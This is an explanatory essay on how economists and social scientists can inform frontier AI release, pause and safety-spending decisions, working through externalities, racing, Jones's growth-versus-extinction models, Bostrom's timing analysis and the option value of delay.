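# How social scientists and economists can inform frontier AI development decisions

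## The decisions and the questions that technical tests leave open

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually test what it can do, such as write working software, find security holes or explain a dangerous laboratory procedure. But the same test result can support different decisions, depending on how people will behave with the model, what competitors will do, how much a given risk is worth avoiding, and who gains and who loses. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and historians have long studied such questions in other industries. They came to frontier AI fairly late, although two researchers then at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, had asked for social scientists' help as early as 2019.

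### What developers and governments decide

AI companies, or laboratories as people in the field call them, face at least six kinds of decision.

- **Whether to start a training run.** A large run ties up money and computing equipment for months, and afterwards the company has an expensive product that it will want to sell.
- **When to pause a run.** A pause gives staff time to investigate or repair a fault, and it gives rivals time to catch up.
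- **Whom to give access.** Use by the company's own staff already counts as deployment. Beyond that the company can admit vetted customers, admit the public, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it can never take back.
- **Which safeguards to add and what price to charge.** A filter against dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones. A high price keeps out some casual abusers along with many people who would have used the model well.
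- **How the model should behave.** Should it do what a user asks, or what would serve the user better in a year's time? How should it handle a contested political question?
- **Which research to fund.** Money for making models safer competes with money for making them more capable.

Governments have slower tools. They can require developers to get a license before acting, have outsiders audit developers' claims, and set liability rules that determine who pays after harm occurs. They can also fund research that companies neglect and negotiate agreements with other states. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, recommends more public funding for research on AI safety and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), and better regulation of AI companies, preferably within a global framework. Government decisions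 interact with developers' decisions, since a strict liability rule changes the value of an early release to a company considering it.

### One release decision, taken apart

Suppose a developer has finished a model that breaks into computer networks more reliably than any earlier one. The company can release it to everyone this month, or wait three months and build better filters against malicious requests. Its engineers can measure how often the model breaks into test networks, what share of malicious requests the filters stop, and how long a skilled attacker needs to get past the filters. Say the model breaks into 40 per cent of test networks and the filters stop 90 per cent of malicious requests. Whether that is good enough to release the model now depends on questions that can't be answered by running it, most of which an existing discipline already studies.

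| Open question | Discipline | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would try to misuse the model, and how many of them would succeed only because of it? | Criminology, psychology | Records of past attacks; uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it |
| What do three months without the model cost its users? | Economics | Estimates of what users would pay; trials that measure changes in output |
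| Will a rival release something similar in the meantime? | Game theory, economics of competition, history | Models of strategic choice; case studies of earlier technological races |
| Who bears the loss if an attack succeeds? | Public economics, law | Tracing costs through insurance, courts and public budgets |
| How will people respond to filters and warnings? | Psychology | Randomised experiments with alternative designs |
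| Which refusals would the public accept as legitimate? | Political science | Surveys; assemblies of randomly chosen citizens |

The harm from misuse depends on attackers' circumstances as well as on what a model can do. An attacker needs a target, a motive, a way to turn the break-in into money, and some tolerance for the risk of arrest. A model that makes the break-in easy may change a great deal if the difficulty of breaking in was what stopped most would-be attackers, but very little if most were stopped by one of the other requirements, and the engineers would measure the same 40 per cent in either case.

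The word "only" in the table's first row implies a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. If a criminal uses the new model for an attack that he would otherwise have carried out with an older one, the release did not cause that attack. The same comparison applies to benefits, so a user who would have done nearly as well with last year's model gains only the difference.

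Economists combine uncertain gains and harms using expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, releasing a model now instead of in three months earns the company an extra 300 million dollars and gives users a further 500 million dollars of benefit beyond what they pay. The chance of a major attack that would not have happened without the model is 2 per cent if the company releases it now and 0.5 per cent if it waits for the better filters. Such an attack would do 100 billion dollars of damage. Releasing now therefore adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 1.5 billion dollars, against gains of 800 million. Waiting is better by 700 million dollars for society as a whole, including the company.

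The company's advisers can also use the same calculation to find how much added risk would make early release break even. This is probably more useful, because nobody knows the chance of an attack to within half a percentage point. With these gains and this damage, the break-even point is 0.8 percentage points. The advisers then need to judge only whether early release would add more or less risk than that. If they think the damage could be twice as large, the break-even point falls to 0.4 percentage points.

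### Why a company's best choice can differ from society's

The company's own calculation is different, because most of the damage from an attack would fall on hospitals, banks and other firms whose networks go down, and on their customers. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Suppose that lawsuits and lost business would cost the company 5 per cent of the damage. Its own expected loss from early release is then 75 million dollars, against 300 million of extra profit, so it does better by releasing at once, even if nobody there is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

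In symbols, let $G$ be the company's gain from releasing early, $U$ the gain to users, $\Delta p$ the added probability of an attack, $L$ the damage, and $s$ the share of the damage that the company pays. The company gains from early release if

$$G > s\,\Delta p\,L,$$

whereas society gains if

$$G + U > \Delta p\,L.$$

The company ignores two externalities when it decides. The damage that falls on others is a reason to delay release, and the benefit to users that it cannot charge for is a reason to release sooner. In the example, the damage is much larger than this benefit, so the company releases too early. For a harmless product that many people need but few can pay for, the benefit is larger, and the company may never release it.

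A government can change the share of the damage that the developer pays in the first inequality. With the figures above, the developer would choose to wait if that share were more than 20 per cent. A liability rule could in principle raise it that far, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and for a large enough disaster even a perfect rule would leave most of the loss with other people. A licence or an audit works before the harm occurs and does not depend on the company's wealth. But the official who grants the licence has to estimate $\Delta p$ and $L$ while knowing less about the model than its developer does.

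The calculation changes if a rival will release a similar model with weaker filters next week. Most attackers can use the rival's model instead, so the three-month wait lowers the chance of an attack by, say, only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 200 million dollars. The wait also costs society less. Users have a substitute, so they lose perhaps 100 million. If 250 million of the company's forgone profit goes to the rival, that part is a transfer and not a loss to society, but the company still loses it, so its private reason to hurry hardly changes. The total cost to society is 150 million. Waiting is still better by 50 million, but that margin is far smaller than the likely error in any of the figures behind it.

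Both companies can reason this way about each other. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, treat racing as a textbook externality, because the developer that wins the race collects the reward while a much wider group bears the risk. They find this pattern at three levels: researchers who advance their careers by moving fast, laboratories within a country, and countries. If they are right, a rule that binds one country's laboratories addresses only the middle level.

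An expected value in dollars does not show whether the distribution of gains and losses is fair, because it gives a million lost by a hospital the same weight as a million gained by shareholders. It also requires a figure for $L$. Insurers can at least try to estimate the cost of a network attack, but human extinction has no obvious price, and the choice of how to value it can determine the result.

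### How economists organised the work

Erik Brynjolfsson (director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab), Anton Korinek (University of Virginia) and Ajay Agrawal (University of Toronto) have done much to turn these scattered questions into a field. Their 2024 draft grew out of a workshop held at Asilomar that March. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), the later version, lists nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (states' use of economic strength against one another), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and transition dynamics.

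Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The agenda also defines it numerically, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, so its growth is the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not account for. Statisticians can eventually check such a threshold, but it is less useful to a developer deciding on a release, because productivity statistics arrive long after the decision.

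The agenda's safety questions bear most directly on a laboratory's own choices. Wladawsky-Berger's list of them includes how the costs of making AI safe compare with the benefits and what incentives companies have to do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues went further in the 2024 draft, asking when it is rational to continue rapid AI progress and when developers should slow down or stop. Among the other challenges, whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete matters for decisions about access and pricing, and AI's effect on deterrence between states matters for any international agreement. Estimating the losses from a delay requires work on growth and innovation.

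The ninth challenge, transition dynamics, concerns the shift from present institutions to those of an economy with transformative AI. In the draft it was a dimension of all the other areas, but by 2025 it had become a separate challenge. Treating it separately seems justified because the pace of change is one of the few things that developers and governments can influence directly. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) starts with more basic questions about forecasting, how to judge welfare and how to make decisions, before turning to applied topics such as catastrophic risk and AI.

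The largest product of this effort so far is *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American non-profit research organisation. The book, dated 4 September, collects sixteen studies that economists had presented at Stanford a year earlier. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER initiative behind it. In their introduction, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that they asked each author to assume that a very powerful AI already exists, something like millions of systems at the level of the best human minds, and to work out what follows for one area of economics.

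Because the studies assume that the technology exists, they don't need to settle when it will arrive, and readers who doubt the timelines can treat the results as conditional. But the assumption also largely leaves out decisions about when to train the technology, whom to give it to and how fast to proceed. Going by the editors' summaries, none of the sixteen studies is about a particular release or pause, and only one, by Charles Jones on spending to reduce existential risk, is mainly about safety.

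Several of the other papers could still inform a decision. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. If so, delaying a model by three months may do less harm than its capability suggests, because users would have spent part of that time waiting for experiments or approvals anyway. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton examine countries that buy AI from abroad. Workers there can lose their jobs while a dominant supplier keeps prices high, so a country may end up worse off even though its productivity has risen. Tests of the model itself would not reveal this, because it depends on pricing and market power.

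NBER rules do not allow the volume to recommend policies. There, Korinek and Lee Lockwood analyse how to tax an economy in which labour income shrinks. But in a separate collection of essays, they argue for preserving governments' capacity to pay for a response, according to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 the three economists and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI research organisation METR, published a short public statement. It launched with more than 200 signatures, sixteen of them from Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). By 15 July it had nearly 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The signatories included Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. The chief economists of OpenAI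 and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026).

According to the four-sentence text, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It describes both large-scale job losses and large gains in living standards as possible. The last sentence is a request that economists, policymakers and technology leaders work to understand the economics of transformative AI and "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it so that it complements humans and benefits society.

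The Decoder noted in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* that the signatories named no policy measures or timelines. They also did not say which of the three groups should do what, how to recognise an AI that complements people, or whether to delay any training run or release. Axios attributes the breadth of the agreement to this vagueness, which seems right. The signatures are good evidence that economists of very different politics take the possibility seriously, but no evidence that they would agree on any decision listed above.

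John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution quickly objected that the statement urged policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. His objection is stronger against new rules than against the request for research. A developer with a finished model must also decide whether to release it before anyone knows what the effects will be. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, argues that steering must come first because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in practice "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, called for collective and democratic choices in place of market forces. The statement does not specify who would make those choices.

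## Weighing faster growth against the risk of catastrophe

Human extinction has no obvious price, but people do accept small risks of death for money, for instance when they take a dangerous job because it pays more. Economists use such choices to estimate what a life is worth to the person living it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford applies these estimates to AI, asking what chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. The paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, gives acceptable risks ranging from zero to more than 90 per cent, and is most useful for showing why they differ so much.

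### How quickly extra consumption loses value

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Jones divides this by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

He also needs an assumption about utility, the economists' measure of how well off someone is. An extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and a number called relative risk aversion, written $\gamma$, describes how fast the value drops. When $\gamma = 1$ (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, without limit. When $\gamma = 2$, utility has a ceiling. If consumption today is 1, death counts as zero and a year of life is worth six, the two formulas are

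$$u(c) = 6 + \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1), \qquad u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c} \quad (\gamma = 2).$$

Under the second formula the average American has a utility of 6 today and can never get past 7, so infinite wealth would make him only a sixth better off.

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if the yearly risk is 1 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life starts at 6 and reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. With more sharply curved utility ($\gamma = 2$), society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is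 up 57 per cent and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent.

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the ratio is 5. Because this is below 6, society should never switch the AI on, whichever formula it uses. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", yet doubling one of them changes the result under the logarithmic formula from running the AI for forty years to never switching it on.

### A worked example

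Jones's second model is closer to how people usually talk about the choice. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, it faces the whole extinction risk immediately and, if it survives, grows faster for ever. In an illustration with the same structure, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and the discount rate (the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms lose weight in the calculation) is 2 per cent.

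With logarithmic utility and growth at rate $g$, utility after $t$ years is $6 + gt$. Adding up all future years with their discounts gives

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.02t}(6 + gt)\,dt = \frac{6}{0.02} + \frac{g}{0.02^2} = 300 + 2500g.$$

Without AI, $g$ is 0.02 and welfare is 350. With AI, $g$ is 0.10 and welfare is 550 if humanity survives. At the largest acceptable risk $\delta$, the gamble is as good as the safe path, so $(1-\delta) \times 550 = 350$ and $\delta = 1 - 350/550$, or about 36 per cent.

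With $\gamma = 2$, utility after $t$ years is $7 - e^{-gt}$, and

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.02t}(7 - e^{-gt})\,dt = 350 - \frac{1}{0.02 + g}.$$

Welfare is now $350 - 25 = 325$ without AI and $350 - 8.3 = 341.7$ with it. The largest acceptable risk is $1 - 325/341.7$, or about 5 per cent.

Fast growth adds 200 units of welfare with logarithmic utility and fewer than 17 with $\gamma = 2$, while extinction destroys all welfare in both cases. Even if consumption became infinite overnight, welfare with $\gamma = 2$ would be only 350 and the acceptable risk 7 per cent. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that result unappealing and counts it as a reason to prefer a $\gamma$ above 1, as much of economics does. Part of the case for the more cautious formula is therefore that its implications for extinction risk seem more sensible.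 Direct evidence on the question is thin, because nobody has observed people choosing between today's living standards and fifty times as much.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much a person already consumes. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would rationally accept more risk for it. In the illustration, someone who consumes half the American average and has $\gamma = 2$ would accept a risk of 10 per cent instead of 5. The value of six applies to Americans, and a calculation for the whole world would need a lower figure for most people.

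### When AI also lengthens lives

AI that speeds up growth fivefold might also speed up medical progress. Suppose it halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5. In Jones's model, each person's yearly risk of dying is part of the discount rate, because they may not live to enjoy the next year. The discount rate therefore falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent if AI succeeds. With $\gamma = 2$, welfare after a success becomes $7/0.015 - 1/0.115$, or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises from 5 per cent to $1 - 325/458$, or about 29 per cent.

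The reason is that extra consumption can only fill the small gap between 6 and 7, whereas an extra year of life brings a full year's utility, nearly 7 units for someone who is already rich. Society then weighs lives that it might lose against lives that it might extend, and the declining value of money drops out of the comparison. Jones's own results, for the largest one-time risk worth accepting, show how much this matters:

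| If AI succeeds, it brings | Weight on the future | $\gamma = 1.01$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | Standard | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | Standard | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | Standard | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | Standard | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Infinite consumption | High | 91.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
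| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | High | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

Halving the death rate is a strong assumption, since in this model it immediately doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real treatments must first go through trials and approvals, which was Benjamin Jones's point about innovation in general. The longer they take, the closer the acceptable risk moves back towards 5 per cent.

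Charles Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he accepts that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway. It starts by valuing a life at 10 million dollars, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death worth 100,000 dollars to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years and the money could remove all of the risk, that would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year.

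Spending probably can't eliminate the risk entirely, so in the full model Jones has to assume how well it works. In the baseline case, the extinction risk is 1 per cent over ten years, money can eliminate at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Relative risk aversion is 2, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When Jones varies one assumption at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9 per cent of GDP (if money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk) to 29.5 per cent (if society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one).

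He then draws all the uncertain values at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the draws it is zero, and in 65 per cent it is at least 1 per cent of GDP, which would be a very large programme. Fewer than one draw in fifty falls in between. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, lowering the assumed risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent brings the best amount to zero.

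This makes the effectiveness of safety spending the most important input to measure, and it has the least evidence behind it. Jones chose a wide range for it because nobody has measured it. The model also sets no limit on the supply of competent people to hire, but a real programme costing 13,000 dollars per American per year would surely run out of them. I therefore put little weight on 15.8 per cent as a budget. The published chapter keeps the weaker conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified under most of the assumptions Jones tried. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

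For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in reduced activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. This shows how much output a rich country will give up when its people are frightened, though Jones does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

### Now, later or never

The second model of *The A.I. Dilemma* compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Adopting now can be better than never adopting but worse than waiting. In the illustration with $\gamma = 2$, if the risk is 4 per cent today but would be 2 per cent in five years, never adopting AI gives 325 units of welfare, adopting it now gives 328, and waiting five years gives 332. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses of this kind in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and in August 2025 added a correction explaining that an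 error in the code had hidden cases in which some pause was best.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt at the timing question. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately lengthens the average life if $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any $x$ below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

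The 97 per cent depends on treating a year of life in the 34th century as equal to next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the same model gives a limit of about 44 per cent. Bostrom's waiting times are just as sensitive:

| Risk at the start, and how fast safety work reduces it | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life after AI is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by a tenth each year | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Launch at once |
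| 50%, falling by a hundredth each year | Launch at once | Wait 29 years | Launch at once |
| 50%, falling by a tenth each year | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |

The effect of a higher discount rate depends on the model. In Bostrom's model of longer lives, it favours waiting, because the gain consists mostly of distant years. In Jones's model without longer lives, it raises the acceptable risk, because most of what extinction would destroy is also in the distant future.

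Bostrom also argues that safety work will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, work could move to less careful countries or into the military, or a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

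On this view, the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, and healthy people in rich countries gain least. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, belongs to the older group, but he calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent under present circumstances. He writes about his own chances of living to 65, so his disagreement is at least partly about how dangerous the technology is, and not only about whose welfare to count.

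### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later life, and extending Bostrom's inequality to count those lives lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose each person alive today would have 100 successors over the coming millennia, each living 80 years whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. That adds 8,000 years to both sides of the comparison, and the acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to $1360/9400$, about 14 per cent. With 10,000 successors, it falls below 0.2 per cent.

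But superintelligence might lengthen the successors' lives too. In the last two rows of Jones's table, a high weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk for $\gamma = 2$ to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only wealth, but raises it to 91 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on his assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

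Even the 50 per cent figure assumes that the alternative is never developing the technology. Future people lose very little from a fifty-year delay, since nearly all of them will be born after it, but they lose everything if humanity goes extinct. Someone who gives them full weight should therefore accept long delays for small gains in safety, and Bostrom himself argued along these lines in 2003. But delay is worthwhile only up to a point, because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, continue in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these risks and favours waiting as long as another year removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and he noted that selfish actors should accept more risk.

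Should a government use such reasoning at all? Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case from future generations proves too much, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which a democracy can't impose. They think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. Jones's selfish baseline points the same way. For the decision to spend something on safety, then, a government can leave the weight of future people unsettled. For the decision on how long to wait, it can't. (Some writers add that AI could make other bad outcomes permanent, which would put more of the future at stake than extinction alone.)

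### Could faster growth make the world safer?

All of this assumes that not building AI is safe, or nearly so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute that. Their simplest model attaches a yearly risk of catastrophe to each level of technology. If $A$ is the level, $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk there and $\dot{A}$ the speed of progress, total risk adds up to

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA,$$

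and the chance of surviving is $e^{-X}$. Progress passes each level once, so doubling the speed halves the time that humanity spends there. Suppose that a dangerous stretch would last 40 years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Then $X$ is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent. At twice the speed the stretch takes 20 years and the chance is about 9.5 per cent.

Faster growth lowers the total risk only if the danger eventually fades, because otherwise a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to fade because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises and later falls as income grows, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which other economists have described for pollution. In the December 2025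 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

I find the argument convincing against permanent stagnation, but it is a much weaker case for building frontier AI faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise some of the reasons themselves.

The result holds when everything accelerates at once. In one counterexample, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. A laboratory that develops a model a year sooner doesn't also bring forward legislation or vaccine factories by a year, so the counterexample seems to fit its situation better than the main result does.

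Some risks also come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new system is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping lowers it. But if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk. Much of the worry about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) is about risks from development.

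The Kuznets curve depends on someone setting safety policy sensibly for everyone. One participant in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of falling behind a rival can drive states to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly allow for this, since their conclusion excludes sufficiently extreme policy failures, but how extreme the present failures are is a question about politics.

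*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, suggests that the argument fails if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. In the simple model, a high peak doesn't reverse the result, since humanity must cross it anyway. But the time horizon matters, because if today's risk were 0.01 per cent a year, standing still would take about 2,000 years to accumulate the 18 per cent risk from the example above. Anyone who discounts the future even slightly might prefer to stand still for a long time, and would prefer to spend on lowering the peak first, as the post also suggests.

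### Using the models with a real estimate

Suppose a minister's adviser accepts $\gamma = 2$ and standard discounting. If she thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 1 per cent, adoption beats abstention in every row of Jones's table that applies to her, and she should ask whether waiting would be better still. If she thinks it is 10 per cent, the answer depends entirely on whether AI will lengthen lives, so she should consult people who run clinical trials. At 40 per cent, she should advise against adoption whether or not AI will lengthen lives. An adviser with logarithmic utility would readily accept a 10 per cent risk, and the two could see that they disagree about the value of wealth rather than about computer science.

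None of the models helps her choose between 1, 10 and 40 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. That difference matters, because the answer is still clearly yes at 5 per cent but is open to serious argument at 10. A laboratory considering a three-month delay has a harder problem, because it needs an estimate of the small amount by which its choice would change the world's total risk, which the survey does not provide.

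## When waiting for information is worth the delay

A developer that can't estimate a risk well today may be able to do so in three months. In Jones's models of growth and extinction, nobody learns about the danger before facing it. If a developer can learn more about a risk by waiting, and a release is hard to undo, delay can be the better choice even when releasing now would do more good than harm on average.

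### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974 for decisions about natural land. Someone who leaves an ancient forest alone can still fell it next year, but if they fell it now and then learn that it was worth more standing, they can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss of flexibility reduces the net benefit of felling, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

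Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs 1,600 dollars and makes one item a year for ever. The item sells for 200 dollars now, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 600 dollars on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth 773. The extra 173 dollars is the option value, the amount the firm gains by keeping its choice open until it knows the new price.

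The release of an AI model can have the same structure. Say that a release yields 30 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1, in whatever unit the company likes. Releasing now is worth

$$0.9 \times 30 - 0.1 \times 200 = 7,$$

so a company that had to decide today should release. But if it can wait, and tests during the delay will show for certain whether the model is dangerous, it will release only a safe one. The delay costs a tenth of the benefit, which leaves 27, and waiting is worth $0.9 \times 27 = 24.3$. The company gives up 2.7 of expected benefit to avoid 20 of expected loss.

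The tests don't have to be perfect. If they detect a dangerous model with probability $q$ and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth $24.3 - 20(1-q)$. This is more than 7 when $q$ is above 13.5 per cent, so even a test that misses six out of seven dangerous models would justify the delay.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends much more on how the company learns. The company could release the model to 5 per cent of users during the delay and then decide about the rest, rather than releasing it to everybody or nobody.

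| How the danger comes to light | Release to everyone now | Wait without releasing | Release to 5% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without users reveal it | 7 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Nothing reveals it before full release | 7 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Only use reveals it, and 5% of users expose 5% of the loss | 7 | 4.3 | 23.4 |
| Only use reveals it, and a single leak causes the whole loss | 7 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

If the company learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same risk later for a smaller benefit. This is true however long it waits if the harm shows up only in use and the company doesn't release the model. In that case, a small release does much better. The company gets 5 per cent of the benefit during the delay (0.15) and loses 10 instead of 200 if the model is dangerous, so the plan is worth $0.9 \times 27.15 - 0.1 \times 10$, or 23.4.

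In the last row, one stolen copy is enough to cause all the damage, so a small release carries the full danger and almost none of the early benefit. The company does better to release the model to everyone or to no one. It should release to everyone if the loss is 200, but with a loss of 300, full release is worth −3, and the company should not release the model until someone finds a way to test it without users.

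The third row also assumes that 5 per cent of users would reveal the harm as reliably as all of them would. This is reasonable for a fault that affects one user in ten thousand, since a trial with five million people would turn it up about 500 times. The assumption is poor for a harm that depends on a few determined criminals, especially if the company admits only vetted customers to the trial. If the trial had only a 5 per cent chance of exposing the danger, it would be worth 5.4, less than releasing to everyone at once.

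### Gradual adoption or earlier use

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about which row of the table is realistic. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back.

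Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

In their numerical example $\mu$ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The formula then puts $\mu$ at about 8 per cent after 20 uneventful years and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch once

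$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta K,$$

where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are its output with the new and the old technology, $\eta$ is the chance that it can't switch back, and $K$ is the present value of what it would lose by being stuck. Sectors that could do little damage switch first. The others follow as $\mu$ falls, slowly to begin with and then faster.

In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower in the second case partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. When the possible damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The inputs are illustrative (the 20 per cent is double the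 median answer in a survey about existential risk), so the 40 years is not a recommendation.

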